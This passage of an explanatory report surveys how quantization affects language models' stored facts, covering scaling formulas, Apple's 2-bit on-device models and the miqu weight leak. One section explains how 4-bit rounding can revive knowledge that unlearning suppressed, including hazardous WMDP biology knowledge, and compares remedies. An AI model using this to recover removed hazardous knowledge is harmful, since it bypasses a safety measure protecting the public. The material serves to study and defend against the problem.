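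The ratio is more trustworthy than the losses, because the Pythia checkpoints went up to only 206 billion tokens, and 10 trillion is almost 50 times that. For Llama3-8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the formula predicts an added loss of 1.94 at 3 bits. In Chang and colleagues' test, the added loss was only 0.67 even on the tenth of documents that rounding harmed most. Ouyang and colleagues could fit a formula of the same form to Llama and Qwen models, but the constants from Pythia evidently do not carry over.

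### Whether the training text is to blame

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why longer training makes a model lose more when it is quantized. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text has compressed more information into its weights, so the same rounding error destroys more. Ouyang and colleagues point out that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. An early model therefore has to work despite large shifts in its weights, while rounding can push a late model's weights outside the narrow range in which they have recently moved. Neither study tested its explanation directly.

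A third possibility is that the main cause is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, rather than the amount of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that in openly released models, rounding damage rises abruptly as the learning rate falls, regardless of how much text the model was trained on. The paper concludes that learning-rate choices explain most of the effect that both earlier studies attributed to training text.

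This objection is strongest against Ouyang and colleagues, because later checkpoints in a single training run have both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text, and the trend persisted when they changed the learning-rate schedule for their 30-million-weight model. This makes a pure learning-rate effect less likely in their results, though a single check on such a small model does not rule it out. If the objection is right, much of the factor of 3.4 in the worked example comes from how developers end training, which they could change without using less text.

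### Models trained at low precision

All of these formulas for added loss describe PTQ. For models trained with rounded weights, Kumar and colleagues propose that a low-bit model behaves like a full-precision model with fewer weights:

effective weights = *N* × (1 − *e*^(−*B*/γ_w))

They fitted γ_w = 2.6745. They also fitted a small offset of 0.3037 in the exponent, but left it out of the formula for simplicity. If capacity is proportional to the number of weights, as Allen-Zhu and Li found, the same fractions should describe how many facts a low-bit model can hold. We can check this against Paudel and Sheshappanavar's measurements. The table uses their model labelled as having 25 million weights, with the better of two learning-rate schedules at each bit width.

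| Bit width in training | Facts held, in bits per weight | Share of full precision | Effective weights predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.72 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.68 | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 1.23 | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 52% | 56% |
| About 1.6 (three allowed values) | 0.41 | 24% | 25% |

The match is striking because Kumar and colleagues fitted their formula to loss on ordinary text, while the other figures are counts of invented facts. It may be partly luck, since the shares at 4 and 3 bits were only 58% and 32% with the more usual schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) also reports that a simpler formula fits quantized training considerably better.

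For a phone with fixed memory, capacity per stored bit matters more than capacity per weight. At 16 bits, facts take up about 11% of the storage (1.72 / 16). They take up 31% at 4 bits with QAT and 30% at 3 bits. The same memory could therefore hold almost three times as many facts in a larger 4-bit model as in a smaller 16-bit one. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that with 8 GB for the weights, effective capacity peaks at 2 bits with uniform formats and at 1 bit when the allowed values are fitted to the weights.

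Models trained at low precision can still be overloaded. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with only three allowed values per weight, along with 16-bit versions for comparison. The low-bit models kept up at first but later fell behind, and the one with 120 million weights fell behind sooner than the one with 1.2 billion.

A lack of spare capacity does not fully explain these losses. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also trained their 25-million-weight model on a third as many people. The full-precision version stored about 0.72 bits per weight, but the low-bit version stored only 0.35. Each low-bit weight has three allowed values and can hold up to 1.58 bits, so a shortage of space did not stop the model from learning the rest.

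### Small changes in loss and large changes in recall

Ouyang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both measured loss, which, like perplexity, can hide lost facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how much it can hide. They trained models with up to about 100 million weights on invented biographies. They divided the people into nine equal groups that appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. The most frequent group supplied half of the biography text and the top two supplied three-quarters, so a model could do worse on all the rarer people with little effect on its average loss.

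Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic during training raised the final loss by only 0.5%, but the model needed 1.32 times as many appearances of a fact to reach the same recall. When Lu and Zhang mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, 4-bit training raised the final loss by about 2%, and the model needed 1.52 times as many appearances. At that ratio, a fact that appeared 40 times in 4-bit training was learned about as well as one that appeared 26 times in 16-bit training. Facts that appeared eight times or fewer were rarely learned at either precision.

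Much of the slowdown came from rounding the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. QAT for phones normally rounds the weights but keeps the gradients at higher precision, so it may slow the learning of rare facts less.

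## What phones ship and whether the laboratory findings apply

Most of the experiments so far rounded the weights of a finished model and then tested what knowledge it had lost. Apple instead uses quantization-aware training (QAT) for its on-device models, and Meta has released phone-sized models made the same way. Both companies also add low-rank adapters, which those experiments left out. The laboratory results may therefore overstate what a phone's model has lost. But phone models are smaller than most of the models tested, and smaller models tend to lose more when rounded.

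### Apple's 2-bit model

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes Apple's 2025 on-device model, which has about 3 billion weights and was trained on about 14 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,700 per weight. Apple used QAT to compress the model to 2 bits per weight, except for the embedding table, which has 4 bits per weight. The embedding table turns each token into the numbers that the first layer works on. At 2 bits, 3 billion weights take 0.75 GB.

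During training, Apple replaced each weight *w* with

*s* × (clamp(round(*w* / *s* + *z*), *q*_min, *q*_max) − *z*)

where *s* is the step, *z* is the zero point, and clamp clips codes to the range from *q*_min to *q*_max. With *z* = 1.5 and codes from 0 to 3, the allowed values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the step. Apple found that training ran more smoothly with this balanced set than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. In the example from the first section, a weight of 0.0371 rounded to zero at 2 bits with a step of 0.08. With the balanced set, it comes back as 0.04. The drawback is that no weight can be zero, so 0.001 also comes back as 0.04.

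Apple trained one scaling factor for each tensor (a whole matrix of weights), whereas many of the experiments used one for every group of 32 or 128 weights. If Apple had rounded a finished model with one factor per tensor, a single outlier could have set the rounding step for millions of weights. Apple avoided this by starting with an estimate of the range where most of the weights lie, clipping the outliers, and adjusting the range during training.

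Apple's report is the better authority on Apple's own model, and it describes a uniform 2-bit format with four evenly spaced values. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, disputes this and describes the method as palettization, which stores each weight as a position in a table of values.

### Recovery adapters

After QAT, Apple froze the 2-bit weights and trained low-rank adapters on the same mixture of data as the original model, to recover some of the lost quality. A layer with rounded weights Ŵ then computes

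output = Ŵ*x* + BA*x*

where A reduces the input *x* to a short list of numbers and B expands that list again. The length of the list is the adapter's rank. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, an adapter of rank 32 adds about 131,000 weights, or 3% as many as the matrix has. If the adapter used 16 bits per weight, it would take a quarter as much memory as the 2-bit matrix. Rank 32 is the size in Apple's toolkit for app developers, and the recovery adapters may use another.

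An adapter of rank 32 can change a layer's output in only 32 independent directions, while rounding errors usually affect every direction. It therefore can't restore the original weights, but it can offset the errors that most harm predictions on the training text. For some facts, this might make the correct answer the model's top prediction again. It probably helps rare facts least, because they contribute very little to the average loss, which is what the adapter is trained to reduce.

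Apple's report gives scores on two benchmarks before and after compression, with the adapters included in the compressed version. MMLU fell from 67.8 to 64.4, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 85.1 to 82.3. Guessing would score 25 on MMLU, so the model lost about 8% of its margin above chance. The collapse that Zhou and colleagues found with 2-bit GPTQ evidently did not happen to Apple's model.

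A companion page from Apple (2025) gives a different account, in which MMLU improved by 1.5% and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, fell by about 4.6%. Apple later updated the page's figures to match the technical report, so these two percentages may describe an earlier version of the model. The report is the better source because it gives the actual scores.

When Apple compares the model with its rivals, it lists an MMLU score of 67.85, which matches the 16-bit version's score. This is higher than Qwen-2.5-3B's 66.37, but the 2-bit model on people's phones scores lower than Qwen. Comparing the 2-bit model with Qwen is a little unfair to Apple, since the 2-bit model needs about an eighth of the memory that Qwen would at 16 bits.

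### The 2026 models

Apple announced two successors in June 2026. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion weights and is dense, so it uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the task. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage, which is plentiful but slow. A small part of the network processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, which are blocks of feed-forward weights. The phone copies these into working memory, alongside shared weights that are always active. The model reselects its experts from time to time as it generates text.

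Core Advanced needs recent hardware. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air, along with Macs. It also reports that Apple trained the new models to imitate the outputs of Google's larger Gemini models, a method called distillation.

Apple compressed both models with QAT but gave no bit widths in the announcement, promising a technical report later that summer. In late October, Simon (2026) was still inferring Core Advanced's properties by watching a Mac run it (*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*). He found a 4.95 GB file in flash storage and another 636 MiB of weights that stayed loaded. Divided among 20 billion weights, the file alone comes to 1.98 bits per weight. If the loaded weights are stored separately, the average is about 2.2. Both estimates come from a Mac, and Apple has not confirmed them.

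Apple's adapters may also make recall vary from one feature to another, so a test through one feature may not show how well the same model recalls facts through another. In the 2025 generation, each Apple Intelligence feature ran through its own adapter on top of the base model. Simon found that Apple had stopped supporting adapters from app developers in the 2026 systems but still loaded an adapter of its own, with 28.7 MiB of changeable weights, alongside Core Advanced.

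Google's equivalent is Gemini Nano, which was available on more than 140 million Android devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). The next version, Gemini Nano 4, includes a Fast model based on Gemma 4 E2B and a Full model based on the larger Gemma 4 E4B (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). In August, Google listed only seven phones that supported Nano 4, all of them Pixel 11 models or new Samsung foldables (Keverenge, *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?*, 2026), so most Android phones with Gemini Nano were still running an earlier version.

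The bit width of Nano 4 is harder to establish. Google has released QAT versions of Gemma 4 for phones, one of them partly 2-bit, but it optimized Nano 4 separately and may have used other settings. Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell* gives the size of a Gemma 4 E2B package for the Pixel 10 as 3.11 GB. The bit width can't be calculated from that size and the "2B" in the name, because "2B" counts only the model's effective weights and the full model has more.

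Meta's Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, would make a good test case because Meta compressed them in two ways. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes one version made by QAT with low-rank adapters and another made by SpinQuant, a PTQ method. SpinQuant rotates the weights and applies the opposite rotation to their inputs, which shrinks outliers without changing the output before rounding. For example, a rotation can turn the four weights (1.6, 0, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which halves the rounding step they need.

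### Differences between tested and shipped models

| | Most experiments | Phone models | Likely effect on lost facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | PTQ | QAT at Apple, both kinds for Llama 3.2 | Fewer losses with QAT |
| Number of weights | Mostly 7 to 70 billion | Mostly 1 to 4 billion | More losses in small models |
| Training text | From billions to about 15 trillion tokens | About 14 trillion for Apple's 2025 model | More losses with PTQ, unclear with QAT |
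| Adapters | None | Apple's 2025 model and the QAT version of Llama 3.2 | Somewhat fewer losses |
| Structure | Mostly dense | Mostly dense, but sparse in Core Advanced | Unclear |

The compression method probably matters most. Apple's 2025 model was trained on 4,700 tokens per weight, which is in the range where the formulas for post-training quantization (PTQ) predict heavy damage. But Apple used quantization-aware training (QAT), which those formulas don't cover. They apply more directly to a small open model that someone downloads and rounds with GPTQ than to the model that comes with an iPhone.

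Rounding could make a sparse model lose facts in a way that a dense model can't. If rounding changed which experts the model picked for a question, the phone might not load the expert that holds a fact the model used to recall. The correct answer might then score poorly, even though the fact had survived rounding and was still in flash storage. DeepSeek-R1 is also sparse, and its score on MuSiQue didn't drop at about 2.5 bits per weight, so changed choices don't necessarily do much harm. But DeepSeek-R1 has more than 30 times as many weights as Core Advanced and picks experts for every token, so a bad choice affects only one step.

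### Recall after quantization-aware training

MMLU and IFEval are weak tests of whether Apple's model kept its rare facts after quantization. MMLU is multiple choice and covers mostly textbook knowledge, while IFEval hardly depends on facts. Apple's human graders scored the 2026 models on truthfulness, among other things, and preferred AFM 3 Core to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Because this compares two generations of models, it doesn't isolate the effect of quantization.

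The most direct evidence on recall comes from Paudel and Sheshappanavar's tiny models, which kept far more biographical facts when they were trained with low-bit weights than when GPTQ rounded the weights after training. Even with quantization-aware training (QAT), a 2-bit model might lose about half of its facts or more. The tiny models kept 52% at 3 bits and 24% when each weight could take only three values, and a 2-bit model would presumably fall between the two. Apple's model may do better because it probably isn't as full of facts.

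In those experiments, however, the models learned all their facts with rounding already in place. Phone models may instead go through a short QAT run after most of their training. MobileLLM-Pro's run used about 5% of the full-precision training budget. If a fact appeared in 40 documents during the original training, a run of that size drawing on the same text would include it only about twice. In Lu and Zhang's models, facts that appeared eight times or fewer were rarely learned. A short QAT run is therefore unlikely to restore rare facts lost when the weights change.

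Training the quantized model to match the predictions of its unquantized original, as Google did with Gemma 3, could help preserve rare facts, because those predictions contain more information than the text alone. But it helps with a particular fact only if the training text mentions it.

A better test would measure the conditional loss from a 16-bit original to its phone version, using open questions about obscure and well-known subjects. Outside researchers could run this test on Gemma 4 or Llama 3.2, because the originals and the QAT versions are public.

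Apple states in its report that the 2025 model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" and recommends it for tasks such as summarizing text. Developers can also connect the model to tools that look up information. Users may therefore notice few of the facts the model has lost.

### More facts in the same memory

Phone makers face a choice between a large quantized model and a smaller unquantized one, because the large model may not fit on the phone at 16 bits. Comparing a quantized model only with its original leaves out this choice. At 16 bits, 20 billion weights would take 40 GB. At 2 bits they take 5 GB, which is less than the 6 GB that 3 billion weights take at 16 bits. The 2-bit figure is illustrative, but it is close to what Simon measured for Core Advanced.

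With memory fixed, a model at *B* bits can have 16/*B* times as many weights as one at 16 bits. It holds more facts in total if each weight keeps more than *B*/16 of the facts that a 16-bit weight would hold, a threshold of 25% at 4 bits and 12.5% at 2 bits. The models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained at 4 bits kept 71%, well above the threshold, but their 4-bit GPTQ model kept only 8%. Allen-Zhu and Li's GPTQ models kept about 35% of their peak capacity, so even PTQ can increase the total in some cases.

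The table uses Kumar and colleagues' formula for models trained at low precision to make a rough comparison for 5 GB of memory. It includes the small offset they fitted and ignores the memory that scale factors take up.

| Bit width | Weights that fit in 5 GB | Share of a full-precision weight's value | Equivalent full-precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 billion | 100% | 2.5 billion |
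| 8 | 5 billion | 93% | 4.7 billion |
| 4 | 10 billion | 70% | 7.0 billion |
| 3 | 13.3 billion | 56% | 7.4 billion |
| 2 | 20 billion | 36% | 7.2 billion |

By this estimate, a 20-billion-weight model at 2 bits is equivalent to almost three times as many full-precision weights as a 16-bit model of the same file size. If scores for obscure facts rise with model size at the rate Li found, this would raise them by about 7 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain comes from going from 16 bits to 4, and the differences between 4, 3 and 2 bits are too small to rely on. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 220 million weights, so the numbers for a 20-billion-weight model are only a rough guide.

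Migdał's results for Qwen3.6 27B suggest that rounding a larger model to 2 bits after training may not bring the same benefit. Someone who has a fixed amount of memory and can't retrain would therefore probably do better with a smaller model at 4 bits than a larger one at 2 bits.

The startup PrismML has compressed a model further than Apple has. Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB* describes Bonsai 27B, which has 27.8 billion weights and takes 3.9 GB in its smallest version. The same memory would hold only about 2 billion weights at 16 bits each. The Decoder reports that each weight in the smallest version has two possible values. A version with three possible values takes at least 7.2 GB, which is too much for an iPhone with 12 GB of memory because a single app can use only about 6 GB.

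It is unclear whether such extreme compression still increases the number of facts a model stores. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, a 1-bit weight counts as 7% of a full-precision one, so 27.8 billion of them would be equivalent to about 1.9 billion full-precision weights, no better than a 16-bit model that takes up the same memory. But *1-Bit Wonder* puts the peak at 1 bit if the allowed values are fitted to the weights.

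For Core Advanced, the fixed budget is mainly flash storage. Simon measured 2.0 GiB of working memory shortly after a long request, including 0.7 GiB for separate safety models. Apple can therefore add weights, and probably facts, without a matching increase in working memory. How many more facts the model can recall depends on whether it loads the right experts for each question.

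## Why quantization can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Suppose a phone maker unlearns a topic in a 16-bit model, checks that the model can no longer answer questions about it, and then rounds the weights to 4 bits for release. The maker hasn't tested the 4-bit version, and in some experiments rounding to 4 bits restored most of the supposedly removed knowledge.

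### Small changes and large steps

Unlearning usually changes weights very little, because larger changes would damage the rest of what the model knows. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, put a typical change at 0.00001 or less and a 4-bit step at 0.05 to 0.1. With a step of 0.05, every weight between 0.025 and 0.075 rounds to 0.05. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.0371 to 0.03711, it still rounds to 0.05. The change survives only if the weight was within 0.00001 of the boundary it was moving towards. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, the chance of that is

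change / step = 0.00001 / 0.05 = 1 in 5,000

In a model with 7 billion weights, all but about 1.4 million would round to the same values as the original model's weights.

The odds that a weight change crosses a rounding boundary depend on the model and the format. When Mishra and Mehreen compared a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model before and after unlearning, 83% of the weights had not changed, and the average change was 0.00003. After 4-bit rounding with one step size per weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights matched those of the rounded original. Formats that use a separate step size for each small group of weights have finer steps. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put the narrowest NF4 interval in Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward layers at 0.00084, so a change of 0.00001 would cross a boundary about once in 84 times.

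The number of unchanged weights doesn't fully explain the failure, however. At 8 bits, 99% of the weights in Mishra and Mehreen's comparison also matched the rounded original, yet unlearning usually survives 8-bit rounding. A weight that crosses a boundary moves by a whole step, which in the example is 5,000 times as far as unlearning moved it. Because few weights cross, the average movement stays about the same, but a few large jumps replace many tiny, coordinated changes. Rounding also adds an error of up to 0.025 to every weight. At 8 bits the step is 16 times smaller, so the jumps are smaller and more frequent, and the rounded weights stay closer to the values unlearning produced.

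Forgetting also seems to be more fragile than ordinary knowledge. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and measured the effect on its training objectives. The objective for forgetting worsened much faster than the one for keeping other knowledge. Rounding errors could therefore undo the forgetting while leaving most of the model's other knowledge intact.

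### The original experiment

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at predicting the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization, which treats that text as an example of a bad answer. Gradient ascent alone made the models useless, so they also combined each method with each of two safeguards. One continues ordinary training on text the model should keep, and the other penalizes the model when its predictions on that text differ from the original model's.

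At full precision, models unlearned with a safeguard retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but this rose to 83% after 4-bit rounding. The table shows results for gradient ascent with the prediction penalty on the news articles. The scores measure how much the model's output overlaps with the correct text, on a scale up to 100.

| Test | Original, 16 bits | Original, 4 bits | Unlearned, 16 bits | Unlearned, 8 bits | Unlearned, 4 bits |
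|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the removed articles | 58.4 | 34.2 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 |
| Questions about the removed articles | 63.9 | 54.4 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| Questions about the kept articles | 55.2 | 48.2 | 23.1 | 24.5 | 45.8 |

When both models are quantized to 4 bits, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the original on all three tests. Its score on the kept articles nearly doubles, so a developer who checked only general usefulness after quantization would conclude that the model had improved. GPTQ and AWQ give nearly the same results as plain rounding.

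The 83% figure needs careful interpretation. For the books, Zhang and colleagues report that retention rose from 13% to 89% with the same method. These percentages match the unlearned model's recitation score divided by the original model's, which is 13.0 over 99.8 at full precision and 75.6 over 85.3 at 4 bits. The 4-bit baseline is lower because quantization had already made the original model lose some of the text. For the news articles, Wang and colleagues report lower retention, 13% at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. These figures match the recitation scores alone, both divided by the full-precision original's score. Their scores for the standard methods are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so this is not an independent replication.

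A model can also answer some of the questions without having seen the articles. Zhang and colleagues trained a model without the removed articles, and it still scored 33.1 on questions about them, compared with 63.9 for the original model. Recitation is the clearer test, at least for the books, because the model trained without them scored only 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits.

### How rounding both loses and revives facts

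Rounding discards small differences between weights, whether those differences encode a fact or suppress one. It can therefore make a model forget some facts and recover others that unlearning had suppressed. In the table, rounding lowers the original model's score on the removed articles from 63.9 to 54.4 but raises the unlearned model's score from 27.1 to 50.9.

Suppose the right answer to a question scores 3 points higher than the next-best answer in the original model. Unlearning lowers its score by 5 points, so it trails by 2. If rounding the weights to 4 bits removes 4 of those 5 points of suppression but also weakens the fact itself by 1 point, the right answer leads by 1 and the model gives it again. The same rounding can make the model lose a fact that unlearning did not touch. If the right answer to that question led by only half a point and rounding lowers its score by 1 point,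 the model gets the question wrong.

Rounding adds no information about the removed articles. If the 4-bit model can reproduce them, the 16-bit unlearned model must still have contained most of the information needed, so unlearning had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

### Later tests on news, books and invented authors

Later experiments have not always found this recovery. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used the same methods on the same news articles and books. They describe 4-bit rounding as undoing unlearning, but the standard methods' scores on removed text mostly fell or stayed about the same after rounding. Some of those models had forgotten little to begin with, so there was little to recover. But gradient ascent with continued training removed all recitation of the books, and none returned at 4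 bits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the same combination, the recitation score rose from 0 to 17.9, so the training settings evidently affect whether removed text returns.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods, mainly on questions about invented authors, with smaller tests on BBC news and famous people. They applied the unlearning to a 16-bit adapter on top of a 4-bit model, then simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits. Accuracy on questions about the authors targeted for unlearning rose from 2.8% to 26.2% after gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% after a variant that also trains on text to be kept. But when they merged the adapters into the model and rounded it with real NF4, as a maker might before release, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4% for the first method and from 4.3% to 0.3% for the second. The recovery therefore applies to adapters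 rounded separately from the model.

Their finding that 8-bit rounding is harmless is also doubtful. In the simulation, every method scored zero at 8 bits on questions about the removed authors, even though some of the models still answered about 60% of these questions correctly at full precision. A fault in the simulation seems more likely than perfect forgetting. Real 8-bit rounding of the merged model raised accuracy after gradient ascent from 7.0% to 11.0%.

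Two unlearning methods developed since Zhang and colleagues' study mostly kept the knowledge suppressed after 4-bit quantization. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that recitation of the removed news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and that recitation of the books stayed below 1. The method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) redirects the model's internal activations. Quantization slightly weakened the forgetting in one model, made no difference in a second and strengthened it in a third.

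### Tests on hazardous knowledge

News articles, novels and invented authors are convenient for testing unlearning because researchers know exactly what the model should forget, but they don't test hazardous knowledge. For that, researchers usually use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that the benchmark's developers withheld 122 especially sensitive biology questions. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the withheld ones.

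Sadhu and colleagues unlearned the biology part of WMDP in Llama-3.1-8B and then quantized the model to NF4. Models unlearned with gradient-based methods regained only a few percentage points of accuracy. The largest reported gain is 5 points in one part of the paper and 7 in another. The methods whose forgetting survived quantization had mostly removed little knowledge to begin with, lowering accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across a wider set of experiments.

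Newer methods did better on WMDP. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgetting held at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of usefulness at 4. In *RepSelect* (2026), rounding raised the probability of the right answers by at most 0.1 percentage points. These results are much more reassuring than Zhang and colleagues', but the models, unlearning methods and scoring all differ. Multiple-choice tests could also miss some recovery, just as they can miss losses in recall.

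### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. Zhang and colleagues' version, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model that most affect the unwanted text. Sadhu and colleagues change only ten feed-forward layers and enlarge any change smaller than the narrowest NF4 interval. They say this guarantees that every change survives rounding, but NF4's outer values are further apart, so the minimum change is too small for some weights. Their model's accuracy on the biology questions fell by a further 4 points after rounding, while its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original model's.

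Abitante and colleagues unlearn with a low-rank adapter, which tolerates a higher learning rate, and merge the adapter into the model before rounding. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Khan and Sohel simulate rounding in all the main weight matrices.

Mishra and Mehreen instead add a margin loss, which penalizes the model if its token scores on the unwanted text stay too close to the original's. For each token *k*, the penalty is

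max(0, 0.5 − |new score − old score|)

The margin loss is meant to force weight changes large enough to survive rounding. But a token's score depends on billions of weights, so it can change by 0.5 even if no single weight moves by nearly a full quantization step. At 4 bits, nine of the ten versions tested recited more of the removed articles than the same method without the margin loss, and the table includes the tenth.

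| Remedy | Data | Removed text at 4 bits, without and with the remedy | Kept text at 4 bits, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger changes in selected parts (SURE) | Books | 75.6 → 16.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
| Low-rank unlearning | Books | 41.2 → 20.3 | 50.2 → 58.1 |
| Rounding simulated on sensitive weights | News | 33.8 → 22.2 | 45.8 → 38.9 |
| Margin loss, best of ten versions | News | 24.4 → 24.2 | 49.0 → 45.6 |
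| Rounding simulated throughout | Invented authors | 26.2 → 4.4 | 54.0 → 4.7 |

The first four rows give recitation scores for removed text and question scores for kept text, while the last row gives accuracy on questions under simulated rounding. The starting methods also differ, so the rows aren't a ranking. The last column overstates the loss of kept knowledge for some remedies, because without a remedy, rounding had undone much of the unlearning in several of these models, including the damage to kept knowledge. Wang and colleagues' 38.9, for example, is well above the 23.1 that the ordinary unlearned model scored before rounding. This doesn't explain the loss under Khan and Sohel's remedy, which left the model unable to answer almost anything about the authors it was supposed to remember.

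Low-rank unlearning had mixed results, although it looks best in the table. In the same test, the model's score on questions about the removed books rose from 25.6 to 36.6. With a different safeguard on the news articles, the low-rank model recited more at 4 bits (28.2 against 22.1) and retained less knowledge (40.0 against 44.8).

Whether forgetting survives rounding also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the training signal into weight changes. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that forgetting on the news articles and books survived 4-bit rounding better with simpler optimizers, such as one that uses only the sign of each change. An even simpler optimizer, which estimates changes by trial and error, was especially robust but forgot less before rounding. On invented authors at full precision, it left the removed answers with a probability of 30.4%,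 compared with zero for the standard optimizer, and its usefulness score was 50.3, compared with 53.2. Alternating between the two optimizers lowered the probability to zero and raised usefulness to 61.5, close to the original model's 63.2. The paper also used WMDP, but to test whether forgetting survived further training rather than rounding.

A maker can also round first and unlearn afterwards. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports doing this with a 4-bit model, which then scored 26.3% on WMDP, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same method gave 24.4% on the 16-bit model, and the 4-bit model's MMLU score was only 0.9 points lower. In either order, the maker has to run the final test on the exact weights and adapters that will ship. This matters even more for phone models that go through QAT, because QAT could restore or remove knowledge in ways these rounding experiments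 don't measure.

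## In what sense extracted weights can be restored to full precision

Anyone who has a model's low-bit weights can restore them to full precision in the sense of converting them to a 16-bit file, but that file will contain no fact that the low-bit one lacked. Recovering the original weights takes more information than the low-bit file contains. Repairing the model until it behaves like the original works in part, though the best methods need the original model. If the maker has published the original, people can download it instead.

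### Converting the file to 16 bits

Conversion software multiplies each stored code by its group's scale factor and saves the result as a 16-bit number. This expands a 4-bit model with 3 billion weights from 1.55 GB to 6 GB, but the weights in each group still have at most sixteen different values. Rounding the new weights with the same scale factors would give the same codes again.

The larger format is useful because much of the software for training models is written for it. It can also store small changes from further training, such as a weight moving from 0.04 to 0.0402, which a 4-bit code with a step of 0.02 can't represent. Anything the model learns this way comes from the new training text.

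A well-known conversion followed a leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model with about 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The repository, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, has no 16-bit original, only versions labelled as 2, 4 and 5 bits, which take 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* both report that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed the model's origin. He said an employee of a Mistral customer had leaked a quantized copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The repository's history also includes an edit under Mensch's name, titled "Might consider attribution".

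Another user then converted the 5-bit version to 16 bits and published it, as 152334H explains in *miqu-1-70b-sf*. A researcher quoted by VentureBeat called the result a good "unquantized" version, but only the file format is unquantized. Neither repository contains Mistral's own 16-bit weights.

152334H gave the 5-bit and 16-bit versions the same prompt. Their replies were identical for the first 22 words and then diverged, probably because the two programs did the arithmetic slightly differently. The page also lists two GSM8K scores for the 16-bit file, 70.4% and 67.7%. That gap between two runs of the same test is larger than the loss one would expect from rounding to 5 bits. Without Mistral's original for comparison, one can't tell from such scores how much accuracy rounding lost or whether any of it was restored.

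People still found the conversion useful. Its page lists 25 further-trained versions and 50 made by merging its weights with those of other models. One further-trained version on Hugging Face scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Any improvement on the leaked model came from the new training. The original quantization was also mild, since the 5-bit file averages about 5.7 bits per weight, far more than Apple's 2-bit format.

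### Why the original weights can't be recovered

With plain rounding, every weight within half a step of an allowed value gets the same code. If the step is *s* and the code is *k*, the original weight *w* could have been anywhere in the interval

*s*(*k* − ½) ≤ *w* < *s*(*k* + ½)

The weight of 0.0371 in the first section falls in the interval from 0.03 to 0.05, where every value produces the same 4-bit code. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has about 87 values in that interval. Two such weights have about 7,600 possible combinations, and a phone model has billions of weights.

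If the original is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the average squared error is

(1/*s*) × ∫ *e*² d*e* = *s*²/12, with *e* running from −*s*/2 to *s*/2

If the original weight is equally likely to be anywhere in a rounding interval of width *s*, the stored value at the midpoint is the best guess, and its root-mean-square error is *s*/√12, or about 0.0058 for a step of 0.02. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so a guess slightly closer to zero would be better on average, but the interval would be just as wide.

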